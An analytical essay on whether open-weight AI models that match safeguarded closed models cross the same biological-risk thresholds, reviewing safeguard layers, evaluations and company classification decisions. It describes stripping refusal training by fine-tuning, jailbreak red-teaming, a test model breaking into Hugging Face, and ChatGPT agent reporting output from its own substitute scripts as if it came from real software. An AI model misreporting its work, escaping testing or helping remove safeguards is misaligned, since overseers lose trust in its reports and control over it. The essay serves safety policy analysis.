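# Whether open-weight models that match safeguarded closed models cross the same danger thresholds

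## Danger thresholds, safeguards and open weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is available only through its developer's own service or through hosts the developer has approved. Several AI companies have published policies that define levels of dangerous ability, for instance in biology, and promise stronger protections for models that reach them. In 2025 Anthropic applied such protections to Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI applied them to ChatGPT agent, both closed models, because neither company could rule out that its model had reached such a level. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai, and from OpenAI itself, have since scored close to such models, but developers cannot apply hosted protections to weights that other people have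 already downloaded. People disagree about what the scores imply about the danger.

### Open weights and the safeguards that stay behind

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a spectrum of model access that runs from internal company use, through hosted services, to the full release of weights, data and code. The important change for safeguards comes when the public can download the weights. Until then, the developer can still tighten filters, monitor use, end a customer's access or shut the model down. After that, the developer can do none of these things and cannot recall the weights, which users can copy, retrain, run on private machines and share.

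How much protection disappears when a model's weights are released depends on where the safeguards (measures that limit misuse) are. Model-level safeguards are in the weights, because the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. System-level safeguards run around the model on the developer's servers. Anthropic (2026) has published an outline, dating from October 2024, of four layers of safeguards. Access controls adjust the protections to the type of user. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, read prompts and answers in real time and can block an answer while it is being generated. Slower monitoring then checks the same traffic more carefully, for example with a model that is cheap to run and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Finally, staff look for new jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its restrictions) and patch them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*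 (2026) lists safety training, monitoring, action against accounts, jailbreak patching, user verification and rewards for people who report flaws as possible measures. Of these, only safety training is part of the weights.

The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, describes tests of several variants of this closed OpenAI model before its release in November 2026. One test asks the model to help evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to try to catch dangerous orders. Variants with full production safeguards refused every request, through system-level blocks. An early variant with the biological classifiers switched off refused 2.1% of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without classifiers. Almost all of the early variant's protection on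 this task had therefore come from safeguards outside the model, and anyone who obtained that variant's weights would have had the model without those safeguards.

A downloaded model comes with its refusal training, but Zhang notes that a motivated user can remove it in private by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a small set of examples). Google says it guards its weights against theft for much the same reason, since anyone who holds them may be able to remove any safeguard trained into the model or deployed with it.

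The same capability can therefore carry different risks under different forms of release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a formula. Expected yearly harm from any one route of attack is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm done by a success. AI's contribution is that product with AI minus the product without it, summed over all routes. The paper then multiplies this sum by an exposure factor, which it sets at 1 for a model open to the public through a hosted service. The factor is lower where the developer vets users, and it can go above 1 for open weights, because people can copy the model, strip its safety training and build it into autonomous tools. The paper's numbers are illustrative guesses and cover only cyberattacks; it found the evidence on biology too thin to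 support any figure. Still, the formula separates a model's capability from the world's exposure to it, and the thresholds mostly concern capability.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger protections. These policies consist of if-then commitments, under which the company applies measures it chose in advance if a model's tested abilities reach the threshold. The research nonprofit METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve developers now have one. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies pledged to set such thresholds. Anterola and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act and a California law, SB 53, increasingly require safety frameworks of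 this sort.

Zhang's April 2026 survey of twelve developers includes OpenAI but not DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba or Z.ai. It therefore provides no thresholds from the developers of most of the open models at issue, so the question is whether those models cross thresholds set by others.

OpenAI sets its own danger threshold and decides whether a model has reached it. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on each covered model before deployment and compile the results into a report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reads the report and can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Test scores alone don't settle the decision, because OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" based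 on all the evidence. Anterola and colleagues object that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and often rely on internal tests that outsiders can't check. This is a serious weakness if the same thresholds are to be applied to other developers' models.

In biology, the lower thresholds of the three best-known policies are these:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026): significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using potentially catastrophic weapons.
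- OpenAI's "High" level: meaningful help to novices in creating known threats.
- Google DeepMind's "uplift level 1": help to low- or medium-resourced actors that adds expected harm on a severe scale.

Google added a still lower "tracked" level in April 2026, for significant but not severe harm. The OpenAI wording dates from April 2025 and may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was redrafting the whole framework after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, during testing.

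Crossing a threshold obliges a developer to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Before OpenAI releases a model at its High level to outsiders, it requires both kinds of safeguard. For a model at Critical, the next level up, it also requires safeguards during development. Anthropic applies AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include classifiers, exemptions for vetted users, a continual search for jailbreaks, and security controls. Google releases a model at its critical level only after an internal body has accepted a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

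Most of these measures work only if the developer runs the model. A company that publishes the weights gives up classifiers, bans and theft protection at once, and keeps only the safeguards it trained into the model. OpenAI therefore lists releasing weights as a change that can make an earlier assessment obsolete, and says that tests for such a release should include fine-tuning, since people who misuse the model will be able to fine-tune it too.

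### Kinds of evidence

The thresholds are about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Most of the available evidence measures something else, from which uplift has to be inferred.

Knowledge benchmarks, which are fixed sets of difficult questions, are quick to run and easy to repeat. The one that comes up most in this debate is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). It has 322 questions, written by PhD-level virologists, on the practical know-how of a virology laboratory, such as working out why an experiment has failed. Expert virologists with internet access, answering questions in their own specialties, get only about 22% right. This expert baseline is a measure of how hard the questions are, and exceeding it does not show an ability to make a weapon. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% when the test came out in 2025. SecureBio puts GPT-6.2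 Astra at about 61%, with a similar score on a newer version of the test that is more resistant to shortcuts.

SecureBio excludes refused questions from these scores, so they measure what the model knows, not the help the public would get from OpenAI's service. This is the right way to score the model for a comparison with open-weight models, because someone who downloads the weights may be able to train away the refusals.

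Agentic tests give a model tools and a multi-step task. In one SecureBio test, an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI model from the scientific papers alone. A variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the task. Such tests are closer to real work than a quiz is, though this one covers only work done on a computer.

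In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and test what the model would contribute to a harmful project. They can follow up on an odd answer, which a benchmark cannot do. But the results depend on who the specialists are and what resources they have, as Zhang stresses.

An uplift trial measures uplift directly, by comparing people who have the model with a control group who do not. Zhang describes one from March 2026 in which novices worked on biosecurity knowledge tasks, some with several leading AI models and some with ordinary internet search. The group with AI was about four times as accurate. This doesn't show that novices could make a weapon, because the tasks tested knowledge and involved no laboratory work. Results also depend on the participants, the time allowed and the tasks. OpenAI keeps laboratory studies and other resource-intensive work for "deep dives" that check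 its automated tests. It sets "indicative thresholds" for those tests, which are scores at which a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability.

### What a rule-out test can settle

Suppose an examiner has only a written test to judge whether a stranger can drive. A stranger who cannot say which pedal is the brake cannot drive, but full marks would not settle the question, because people can learn the rules of the road without ever having driven.

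The written test is a rule-out test, because a low score shows that the skill is absent but a high score does not show that it is present. The VCT can rule out danger in the same way. A model that fails at laboratory troubleshooting would be a poor guide for a novice trying to grow a virus. A model that outscores virologists might be a good guide, but the novice might still fail for lack of materials, manual skill or patience, which the test does not measure.

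A low test score shows that a model is below a danger threshold only if the test covers something an attacker needs and the evaluators have elicited the model's best performance. The second condition is hard to guarantee. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, because people keep finding better prompts and tools. The problem is worse with open weights, because anyone can keep trying to get more out of the model, including by fine-tuning it, for as long as copies exist.

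David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, goes further. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This seems to reverse the asymmetry of the driving test, but the two are easier to reconcile when we consider what a test measures. When evaluators can stage the harmful act itself, a model that succeeds has proved it can do it. For example, they can build a computer network and see whether a model breaks in. Nobody can responsibly stage the making of a biological weapon, so in biology evaluators mostly test parts of the task, and a high score on one part proves much less. Krueger's doubt about safety is still a fair warning against relying too much on a low score.

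A model can thus be in any of three positions: evaluators have ruled the danger out, found it, or done neither. Treating a model in the third position as over a threshold is a precautionary classification, not a finding. In 2026, OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. That was reason enough for caution, but it did not establish that the model had met the threshold. OpenAI made that finding on 1 September, when it reported in *Path to Astra* that, after further tests, it believed the model did meet the threshold.

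### The question and three answers

Open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by six months to a year, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that Zhang cites. A closed model that its developer placed above a danger threshold as a precaution in 2025 is now well over a year old, so open models may already match it. If an open model scores about the same as such a model (parity, for short), must we presume that it crosses the same threshold?

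One answer is yes, because if the evidence could not rule out danger in the closed model, equal evidence cannot rule it out in the open one. On this view, the open model should count as over the threshold until someone shows otherwise. A second answer is that a threshold is part of the policy of the developer that set it, and that only an assessment of a specific model can show whether that model crosses it. A third answer is to set the threshold aside and consider marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible.

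## How Anthropic and OpenAI classified Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

All three answers start from what Anthropic and OpenAI decided in 2025, and the two companies reached their decisions differently. In Anthropic's trial, people with its model wrote much better weapons plans than people without it, although the improvement fell just inside the range Anthropic had called acceptable. OpenAI's model did about as well as its predecessor on many biology tests, but the company worried that a series of small improvements had added up to something dangerous.

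### The decision to protect Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It had decided how to protect Opus 4 before it finished testing the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) traces the decision to the weeks after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3 protections, but it had improved on some proxy tasks for weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. The company therefore decided to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protections even if nobody had shown that it needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready before they became necessary and to get practice in running them.

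Anthropic's policy at the time also favoured protection in cases of doubt, requiring the higher standard both for models that had reached the threshold and for models that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below it. The threshold was significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. In practice Anthropic concentrated on biology, where it thought the consequences could be largest, and it measured help against what people could do with the tools of 2023. It announced ASL-3 for Opus 4 because it had not been able to show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

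The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic aimed them at long, repeated help with a weapons project rather than single facts that anyone could look up. Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls against theft of the weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave its systems, so that copying a large model's weights would take a long time.

Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It still had not settled the question when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, according to the model summaries on its website (Anthropic, 2026). It has since retired Opus 4.

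### The plan-drafting trial

The most direct evidence about Opus 4 came from an uplift trial described in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (the technical report published with the models). Groups of eight to ten people, hired through two outside firms, had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

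The control group averaged 25% (± 13), the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (± 11) and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% (± 13). Dividing each model group's score by the control group's gives the uplift ratio, which Anthropic reports as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The ratio for 3.7 Sonnet had been 1.53 on the same rubric. All participants, including those with Opus 4, made critical mistakes in their plans.

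Anthropic derived two thresholds from an analysis of the threat, independently of these scores. A ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable. A ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but close enough to 2.8 that Anthropic concluded it could not rule the danger out.

This was reasonable, because the trial was too small to distinguish a ratio of 2.5 from one of 2.8. The ratio would have been 2.8 if the Opus 4 group had averaged 70% instead of 63%, or if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. Both 70% and 22.5% are well within the ranges Anthropic gives. But a true ratio of 2 would also fit the data. The trial is much stronger evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans than it is of how much it helped.

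With a control group at 25%, no model could have scored in the range of significant added risk. A ratio of 5 would have required an average score of 125%. Raw uplift presumably means the difference between the two scores, in which case 0.8 was also impossible, because a perfect score would have been a gain of only 0.75. Anthropic describes uplift trials as the usual way to show that a model *has* crossed a threshold, but this trial could only support a finding of "acceptable" or "unclear", and Anthropic chose "unclear" for Opus 4. The mismatch may have arisen because Anthropic derived the levels from an analysis of real-world risk and then applied similar ones to a written exercise.

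Anthropic was unsure how far a good written plan predicts a real attack, and it had little laboratory evidence to go on. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions a 2024 pilot study in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but even the people without it did surprisingly well.

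Anthropic has since run other trials, in which people worked on virology protocols. The task and participants were different, so their uplift ratios aren't comparable to the 2.53.

Even this limited kind of evidence was rare in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven developers, lists a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, including DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

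### The other tests, and why Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4

Anthropic ran several other biology tests on both models and set a level of concern for most of these tests. The table shows the results of the ones relevant to ASL-3.

| Test | Anthropic's level | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a plan (uplift trial) | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
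| Agentic virology task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Agentic virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on at least 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| DNA design that evades order screening | A workable design that gets past several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
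| Laboratory skills, four multiple-choice sets | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |

Opus 4 was above the level of concern on the VCT and on one of the agentic tasks, but below it on most of the other tests. For the agentic task, Anthropic had said that a score above 80% would count as evidence that a model was over the threshold, and Opus 4 scored 83%, counting the best of five attempts. Anthropic reported that this result made it more concerned, but did not treat it as proof that Opus 4 was over the threshold.

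Anthropic also relied on expert red-teaming, for which it set no numerical level. Specialists from Deloitte spent three days with the models and concluded that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, though it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested.

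Together, the measurements showed that Opus 4 was clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet at the tasks most like the real threat, but not that it would significantly help a person with a science degree obtain a weapon. Determining whether it would required Anthropic to judge how much the remaining errors and the missing laboratory skills mattered. Anthropic did not assume that these limits would prevent significant help, and it applied the protections while it continued to investigate.

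Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4, although its results on several of the same tests were not low enough to rule out the danger. Both of its scores on the agentic virology tasks were above 50%, in the range where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. It beat the virologists on the VCT and tied with Opus 4 on the weapons questions. Anthropic based its decision on the overall evidence, including a much smaller gain in the plan-drafting trial. Red-teamers also reported that the model was about as capable as 3.7 Sonnet and clearly less capable than Opus 4. The trial result is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because participants used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic did not expect further testing to change the outcome.

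The knowledge tests did not separate Opus 4, the protected model, from the cleared ones. On the VCT, Opus 4 scored only slightly higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic regarded the test as saturated, meaning that models already scored too high for it to be informative. The VCT contributed very little to the decision, so an equal score on it is weak evidence that an open model crosses the same threshold. The decision rested mainly on the trial, the agentic tasks and the red-teaming, and Anthropic keeps some of its biology results and thresholds secret because they are sensitive.

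### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It combined a model from the same family as o3 with a remote web browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to the user's files and accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treated the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, but said the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

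OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High because its previous models had already been very close to that threshold and the agent was a little better. OpenAI believed that several improvements could together push a model over the threshold, even if each one looked minor.

This argument is appealing because a company that compares each model only with the previous one can find every difference too small to matter, and end up with a dangerous model without ever changing a classification. But the argument doesn't establish where the threshold is. It would have applied almost as well to the model before ChatGPT agent, or to the one after.

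The results of OpenAI's own biology tests fit this picture of slow progress:

- On 350 unpublished questions about virology experiments, ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models. All of the models, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%.
- On 108 questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any earlier model but stayed below the median expert, at 42%.
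- On questions about tacit knowledge, the kind that people normally pick up from colleagues or by doing the work, it beat the 63% that marks the 80th percentile of experts with PhDs. It did not reach the 80% that experts achieved by consensus.

According to OpenAI, outside evaluators at SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks where searching through many sources was of little use. They gave it 15 VCT questions that o3 usually got wrong, and it got them wrong too. It did better than o3 on ten very hard questions that required finding and combining particular publications, answering four correctly against o3's average of 1.5. It was also better at handling several connected requests at once. But it was not reliable. When it could not install a piece of protein-design software, it wrote its own substitute scripts and reported their output as if it came from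 the real software.

Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had no safety training. They thought it could save a lot of time for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could have set even a semi-experienced person back by months. This fits poorly with a High classification, since OpenAI defines High by the help a model gives to novices. But the experts also warned that the real danger was a resourceful novice who kept trying.

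OpenAI classified the launched product, including its tools, rather than the model's weights alone. Most of the improvement over o3 depended on search and other tools, so without the browser the same model would probably have performed much like o3, which OpenAI had not placed at High. Anyone comparing an open model with ChatGPT agent therefore has to give the open model similar tools. This is fair because people who download an open model can connect it to a browser and a terminal themselves.

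### OpenAI's study of novices

OpenAI also tested novices directly. It recruited contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not in biology, and gave them at least a day to get used to the product. Each then took two one-hour quizzes of 10 to 15 long-answer questions about making a known biological agent. They could use search engines and other resources but no language model for one quiz, and could also use ChatGPT agent for the other.

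On the quiz about one agent, the average score was 44.7% (± 4.3) without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% (± 7.9) with it. On the quiz about the other agent, the averages were 37.8% (± 7.4) without it and 36.9% (± 9.7) with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's *d* of 0.6. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. OpenAI then tested whether the effect was larger than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Because the test was one-sided, p-values this close to 1 are fairly good evidence that the effect was smaller than 0.6. They do not exclude a modest benefit, such as the gain of almost six points on the first quiz.

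Comparing this study with Anthropic's trial doesn't show that ChatGPT agent was less dangerous than Opus 4, because the test conditions were too different. Anthropic's participants used a model without safeguards for up to two days, while OpenAI's used a pre-release version of the actual product for an hour per quiz. OpenAI reports the study in its chapter on safeguards, as evidence that novices could not easily get dangerous help from the product. A low score might mean that the model lacked the knowledge to help, or that it had the knowledge but the safeguards blocked it. Only the first explanation would apply to a model with downloadable weights.

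OpenAI's other figures suggest that the model needed the safeguards around it. Red-teamers with relevant PhDs wrote especially difficult prompts to extract dangerous biological information. Without those safeguards, the trained model gave a safe response to 87.9% of them. For the rest, OpenAI relied on monitors that check all of the product's traffic and on banning users.

OpenAI measured a small improvement in ChatGPT agent over a model that was already near the High threshold, mostly due to better use of sources. It judged that such improvements accumulate and, given that judgement, classified ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution. It had less direct evidence of uplift than Anthropic had for Opus 4.

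### Later models

Both companies have gone on making precautionary classifications. Anthropic's summaries show how it placed later Claude models, and on what grounds:

| Release | Model | Classification | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | ASL-3 | Anthropic could not clearly rule out ASL-3 risks |
| October 2025 | Haiku 4.5 | ASL-2 | Below Sonnet 4, a cleared model, on most tests |
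| February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | ASL-3 | At or below Opus 4.6, an ASL-3 model, on automated tests |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | CB-1 | Broadly more capable than models already treated as CB-1 |
| October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | CB-1 | Automated tests only: level with Sonnet 5 or better, but below Opus 5 |

CB-1 is Anthropic's current name for its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic introduced the name in version 3.0 of its policy, which it first applied to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The next threshold up, CB-2, is for help with new kinds of weapons.

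Anthropic based several of these decisions on comparisons with models it had already classified. It cleared Haiku 4.5 because the model mostly scored below one it had already cleared, and it applied safeguards to Sonnet 4.6 after tests placed that model at or below one that already had them. These comparisons were within a single family of models, whose training Anthropic knows in full.

Anthropic treated Opus 5 as CB-1 because it was more capable than earlier models, but it had classified those models conservatively, without being sure that they belonged there, so that uncertainty also carries over to Opus 5. Anthropic's wording has sometimes become firmer. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in its website summary of the same model, it wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold.

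Anthropic now has the same doubt about CB-2. When it released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it warned that it might soon be unable to clearly rule out the next level. By June 2026 it had concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It therefore restricted access to biology research that could be used for good or harm, which the CB-1 classification alone had not required for earlier models. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* takes this as a sign that companies now make many real decisions before a model has clearly crossed a threshold, and proposes formal warning levels between the existing thresholds.

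Evidence at this level is also hard for outsiders to reproduce. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 and found that most of it came from human red-teamers, who saw the model fail at strategy, new ideas and sound technical advice. Benchmarks played a smaller part. The newest release, from November 2026, keeps the same division of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one model under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

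The clearest later example at OpenAI is GPT-6 Astra, whose Critical classification in cybersecurity began as a precaution and was supported by a finding within weeks. OpenAI had classified the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol only as High. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security flaws and develop new attacks that exploit them, even against many well-defended systems and without a human directing the individual steps. Anthropic's biology classifications are not based on a comparable demonstration. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it treated the model as CB-1 because the model was about as capable as earlier ones that Anthropic had classified conservatively.

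## The case for presuming that a comparable open model crosses the threshold

Anthropic classified Opus 5.5 by comparing it with earlier models that it had never been able to clear. The case for presuming that an open model crosses a threshold extends this reasoning to other developers' models:

1. The developer of a closed model could not show that the model was below a danger threshold, and protected it for that reason.
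2. An open model does about as well on the evidence that left the closed model in doubt.
3. While such a doubt lasts, people should treat a model as over the threshold.
4. Nobody can enforce safeguards on the open model once its weights are public.
5. People should therefore treat the open model as over the threshold, and as at least as dangerous as the closed one.

The argument is that results too weak to clear the closed model are also too weak to clear an open one. It holds even if neither model could help a novice make a weapon. However, an open model that matched Opus 4 only on the VCT would not satisfy the second premise, because the VCT hardly affected Anthropic's decision.

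The rule about doubt is a choice, and Anthropic had adopted it by 2025. It places little burden on the developer of a closed model, who can add classifiers and still release the model. The burden is much greater for an open model, because the only complete precaution is to keep the weights private.

*BioTIER* (2026), a test of how well models refuse dangerous biology requests, cites a May 2026 Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. Both closed models were under precautionary classifications. Similar scores may not reflect similar ability, however.

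The premise about safeguards has the strongest support. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology, whereas Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test on it. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found that GLM-5.2 may resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but added that people who host an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning removed an open model's safeguards and recovered hazardous information about pandemic agents.

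### How soon other developers follow

Steven Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, made an early version of the case a week after Anthropic released Opus 4. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, Adler (2025) argued that when one developer's model reaches a new level, several others will usually reach it within months. His example was DeepSeek, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model four months after OpenAI previewed it. Adler thought Anthropic had no secret technique. Models become more capable as developers add data and chips, and other companies can obtain both.

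If developers use similar methods on a similar scale, their models will probably have similar abilities, whatever the benchmark scores. But the DeepSeek example concerns general reasoning, as Adler acknowledged, and the abilities that companies fear are more specific. A model could match o1 at mathematics even if its developer had left most virology out of the training data.

Adler chose DeepSeek as his example because anyone could download a model from such a company, nobody could enforce safeguards on it, and its developer would be outside US jurisdiction. Anthropic had tested a DeepSeek model in early 2025 and called it the most concerning model it had tested, because it had few if any guardrails against answering sensitive biological questions. The model was not yet very capable in that area, and Adler asked what would happen when DeepSeek released one that was.

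Adler acknowledged weak points in his argument. Companies hold finished models back for different lengths of time, so the gap between two announcements is a poor measure of how far apart the developers are. The real gap could be larger or smaller, and another company might already have had an unannounced model equal to Opus 4. Anthropic might also have been wrong about the danger, since few people want to attack others with a biological weapon, and laboratory materials might be a greater obstacle than knowledge. Adler did not find these possibilities likely or comforting enough to rely on.

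He overstated the evidence when he called Opus 4 the first model to "demonstrate" a certain level of bioweapons capability, because Anthropic had only failed to rule that level out. If other developers were months behind Anthropic, they were months away from a model whose danger was equally uncertain. That is still enough for the argument above, which requires only that the uncertainty about Opus 4 also apply to comparable models.

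### Counting the expected deaths

Adler did not estimate how many people might die, but Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research did so in June 2025, also in response to the Opus 4 decision. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had this ability. The figure is an average. In most years nobody would die, but in a rare year a pandemic would kill millions.

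Greenblatt said COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thought such open models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of exactly 0.1 points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 would take about 0.33 points. The worst cases may explain some of the difference between 30,000 and 100,000, because a pandemic could be much deadlier than COVID-19 and one well-publicised attack could inspire others. The estimate depends heavily on how many would-be bioterrorists are at least slightly competent, and Greenblatt called it very uncertain.

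A survey offers a rough check. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the median expert's answers for 2028:

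- 0.3% as a baseline;
- 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza;
- 0.4% if AI did that, but leading models had to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, and DNA-synthesis companies had to screen customers and orders.

The protections therefore remove 0.85 percentage points of risk. If every such epidemic killed 100,000 people, that reduction would equal 850 expected deaths a year. If each one killed as many people as COVID-19, it would equal 255,000. Greenblatt's figure corresponds to an average of about 12 million deaths per epidemic, so the survey is compatible with it, but also with a figure a hundred times smaller. Part of the reduction comes from screening DNA orders, which governments could require whether or not developers publish weights.

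Greenblatt valued the expected loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that open weights bring ordinary economic benefits of that size. He still did not oppose release, because he was more worried that very powerful AI systems would later take control away from people, which he thought was roughly 30% likely. Open weights help researchers outside the AI companies work on that problem by letting them retrain a model, study its internal workings and use versions that do not refuse. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thought these benefits probably outweighed the deaths, but he considered them too uncertain, and the deaths too many, to campaign for release.

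He wanted campaigners to press companies that had committed to withholding weights above a threshold to do so, or to argue publicly for changing that commitment while acknowledging the downsides. He also wanted developers to filter virology out of the training data, which he guessed might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and to support stricter screening of DNA orders. His view of release would change for models that could speed up AI research by about half, survive and copy themselves without human help, or accelerate research into new biological weapons. It would also change if closed developers gave safety researchers much better access.

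One reader replied that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If that is right, a ban on releasing weights that covered only the most capable models would preserve much of the benefit Greenblatt had in mind.

Greenblatt applied his reasoning to a real model that August, when OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. In a post on its biology test results, he gave a 25% chance that the model would turn out to meet OpenAI's High threshold. He expected the release to cause perhaps 2,000 additional deaths but tentatively supported it. He would have estimated more deaths if OpenAI had been the only developer releasing such models.

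Greenblatt took the deaths seriously at a 25% chance, so a person can treat a model as dangerous without believing it probably is. But he also supported the release. Presuming a model is over a threshold does not settle whether its developer should withhold it, unless the developer's policy requires it or the harms clearly outweigh the benefits.

### Why an open model might cross sooner

The argument so far has assumed that an open model crosses the threshold at the same capability as a closed one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that it should cross at a lower capability. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.ai. Z.ai's involvement is notable because the conclusion counts against its own products and, according to The Next Web, the company had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

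Tse and colleagues compare a closed model as its developer deploys it, with refusals and monitoring, with an open model as a capable misuser could modify it. They judge risk along four dimensions. One is the deployment environment, which covers where people use the model and under what oversight. A hosted service can apply the same limits to everyone, while downloaded weights may end up in a hospital's software or in a private project that nobody supervises.

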